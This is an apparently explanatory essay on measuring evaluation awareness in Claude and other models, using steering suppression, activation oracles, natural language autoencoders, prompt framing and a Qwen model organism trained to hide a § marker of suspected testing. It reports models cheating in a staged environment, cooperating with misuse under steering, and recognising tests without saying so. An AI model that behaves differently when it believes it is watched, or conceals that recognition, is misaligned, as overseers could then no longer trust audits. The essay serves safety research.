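Anthropic used better controls for Claude Opus 4.6. It compared four test-related vectors with vectors that, unlike random features, were built in the same way but from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Only the Testing vs. Conversation vector clearly increased misbehaviour in the longer audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the developer. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. On tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector, although the model's voiced suspicion of being tested sometimes fell substantially. Deception of users and sycophancy also stayed near zero. Scores on two sets of biology questions did not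 change, so there was no sign that the model had been deliberately underperforming on them.

These null results would be more reassuring if suppression had removed the model's recognition that it was being tested. To check, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the blackmail test, suppression almost eliminated voiced suspicion, but the rate at which the oracle detected unspoken recognition fell only partly and remained fairly high. So Opus 4.6 may still have been treating the scenario as a test when it declined to blackmail anyone.

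The oracle probably overstates the problem, because the researchers read 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any one of them suggested a test. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per token and errors were independent, 39% of transcripts would be counted by accident. Still, auditors can't take a fall in voiced suspicion as proof that the model has stopped recognising tests. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a rating of "Uncertain" to the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, with evaluation awareness as its main concern.

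Similar experiments on other models have had mixed results. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that steering several open models toward or away from test awareness had a significant effect on their safety-related behaviour. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a summary of the same work, notes that the effect differed from model to model. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing test awareness did not increase self-preservation bias in either of two models. The check would have been most useful for Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned tests in 42.6% of cases and showed little bias, but outsiders can't steer that model.

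In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three vectors, which represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions again rose modestly, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, suppressing the monitoring vector had the largest effect, though the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. The difference between testing and monitoring matters for predicting behaviour in deployment because companies monitor real use too. A model that behaves well because it expects someone to read its output might continue to do so after release.

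Suppression also relies on the assumption that the model wouldn't suspect a test in deployment. In its assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic points out that suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, and that the same suspicion might arise when a real user makes a suspicious request. If so, removing it makes the experiment less like deployment.

### Readings that need no steering

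A model can also mention tests less often while getting better at recognising them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Asking afterwards doesn't show whether the model recognised the test during the task, because the question may prompt it to consider the possibility for the first time.

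Natural language autoencoders offer a reading from the task itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with a model whose activations they want to understand and make two more copies of it. One copy, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation:

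$$h \;\rightarrow\; V(h) \;\rightarrow\; R(V(h)) \approx h$$

Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original activation. A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to reconstruct, so the descriptions become more informative over training. The method needs no examples of correct descriptions and doesn't interfere with the original model.

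Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when this method was applied to Claude on the blackmail test, some descriptions included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though Claude had written nothing of the kind. On a test for destructive actions while coding, descriptions suggested awareness of evaluation 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned being tested. They also did so on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

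These readings avoid the problem of forcing because they don't involve adding a vector. They also address what the model took the unsteered scenario to be, which is the question suppression handles worst. But the verbalizer begins as a copy of Claude and may infer things the original model did not. If an activation encodes a neat coding problem with a hidden flaw, the verbalizer might infer that the problem comes from a benchmark even though the original model had not. The low rate in real conversations doesn't exclude this, because an ordinary text classifier could also distinguish benchmark problems from everyday chats. Real coding requests that closely resemble SWE-bench problems would make a better comparison.

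Anthropic's verbalizers are trained for reconstruction, and a false description can sometimes help with that. They have produced false details, including a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Readers can easily catch an error like this, but not a false claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

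Natural language autoencoders helped auditors in a trial where the correct answer was known. The auditors tried to discover the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 without access to the training data that produced it. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoders and in under 3% without them.

In its audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation and applied a verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. It found signs of evaluation awareness, usually unspoken, in 7.6% of turns, and 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real internal coding work showed unspoken awareness. Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake, which the coding sample did not represent. A probe built from matched prompts agreed only weakly with the verbalizer,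 so at least one of the two measured evaluation awareness poorly.

Anthropic also saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios with especially high rates of unspoken awareness and the others. This is some evidence that recognizing a test did not greatly improve Mythos Preview's behavior, although the scenarios differed in many other ways.

### How often models recognise tests, and what they do differently

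Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, maintains the company's view that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. For the reasoning, it refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge then scores it. For a 6, the internal readings must link the model's view that it is being tested to a specific choice it made.

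Each high score in the 43% therefore includes a judgement that recognising the test influenced a choice the model made. But that choice could be anything from adding a caveat to refusing to sabotage a project, and the figure doesn't show whether the model would have behaved better or worse otherwise. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. I think this is right, and it matters more as the percentage rises. If recognition changed nothing important, 43% would be no reason to distrust the audit, but if recognition changed a great deal, even a much lower figure could hide a serious problem. Suppression experiments can estimate this effect, though imperfectly.

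Changing the prompt is a simpler way to get one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In one staged environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%.

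peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers one environment chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect. It is nonetheless good evidence that being told about a test can change this model's conduct. It also suggests that the model was not already treating the environment as a test of its behaviour in most runs, or the line would have told it nothing new. But the model may have read the line as a hint to behave well, much as an employee might react to a notice about inspections.

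### A model organism with a visible marker

Researchers can't easily check any of these readings on Claude, since nobody knows for certain which prompts it recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to provide this information. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic documents about fictional models called X100, which add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to keep using the symbol without mentioning it or evaluation in its written reasoning. The original Qwen model almost never produced the symbol.

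The researchers then tried to change the model's view of its situation with sentences in the prompt and with a steering vector. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Prompts | No framing | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Vector toward evaluation | Vector toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 100% | 79.1% |
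| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real user messages) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

Prompts were generally more effective than the vector. The MMLU row is the most worrying for auditors because, on these prompts with strong signs of a test, steering toward deployment left the symbol in place nine times out of ten. A single sentence in the prompt removed it almost completely. A suppression experiment that steered on such prompts would mostly have measured a model that still recognised the test.

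The comparison may make the prompts look more effective than they are, though. The model learned a rule about evaluations that was stated in words, so a sentence denying that this is an evaluation can directly stop the model from applying the rule, even if it would otherwise take the question for a test item. Telling the model it was in deployment, which does not strictly contradict being evaluated, left the rate on MMLU at 98.3%.

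The organism is also a poor stand-in for Claude in a honeypot. Its symbol tracked the exam-question cues that the original Qwen model had mentioned, but not that model's suspicions about why someone was making a request. On scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers, even when the prompt labelled them as evaluations. An earlier organism by Tim Hua and colleagues adds type annotations to its code during evaluations. Steering it toward deployment reduced that behaviour, which is a more favourable result for suppression, but that organism had learned its cue through training.

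Donnelly and colleagues next checked whether three kinds of internal reading could predict the symbol before it appeared. All the tools came from the original Qwen model, so they had no information about what the symbol meant. At the most informative token, the best linear probe had a median score of 0.66 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. The Jacobian lens reached 0.72 and an activation oracle 0.63. None of the three reliably beat chance on every benchmark. The study did not include natural language autoencoders, which need the same test. The results are a reason to be cautious about the oracle's readings of Opus 4.6, though that is a different oracle on a different model and may do better.

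### Sycophancy vectors and models that notice steering

A vector that reliably changes how often a model mentions tests may represent something other than recognition of being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy and with features related to scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). Both increased measured evaluation awareness by a similar amount. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic also seemed better at detecting signs of an evaluation.

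One explanation is that a model eager to meet people's expectations pays more attention to who is asking and why. It would then mention tests to please the researcher, without planning to deceive anyone. We would also expect the steering result if both sets of features shared a component, or if many directions had this effect. Still, the result undermines the inference from the audits that a model which behaves better when it recognises a test must be hiding worse intentions. Suppressing a vector that partly represents eagerness to please could make the model behave better or worse, depending on whether the person it is trying to please wants it to behave well.

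Models can also learn to detect steering. The vector that Macar and colleagues trained made Gemma much better at detecting and naming injected concepts. A model with this ability could notice a suppression vector and conclude that researchers were studying it, so the intervention might cause the recognition it was meant to remove.

There is little sign that this happened to Sonnet 4.5, since steering with random features made it mention tests less often. The prompts in Macar's experiments also told the model that someone might inject thoughts, whereas auditors give no such warning. Future models may still learn about steering from published audits. While the vector is active, auditors could look for signs that the model suspects tampering, as well as signs that it suspects a test.
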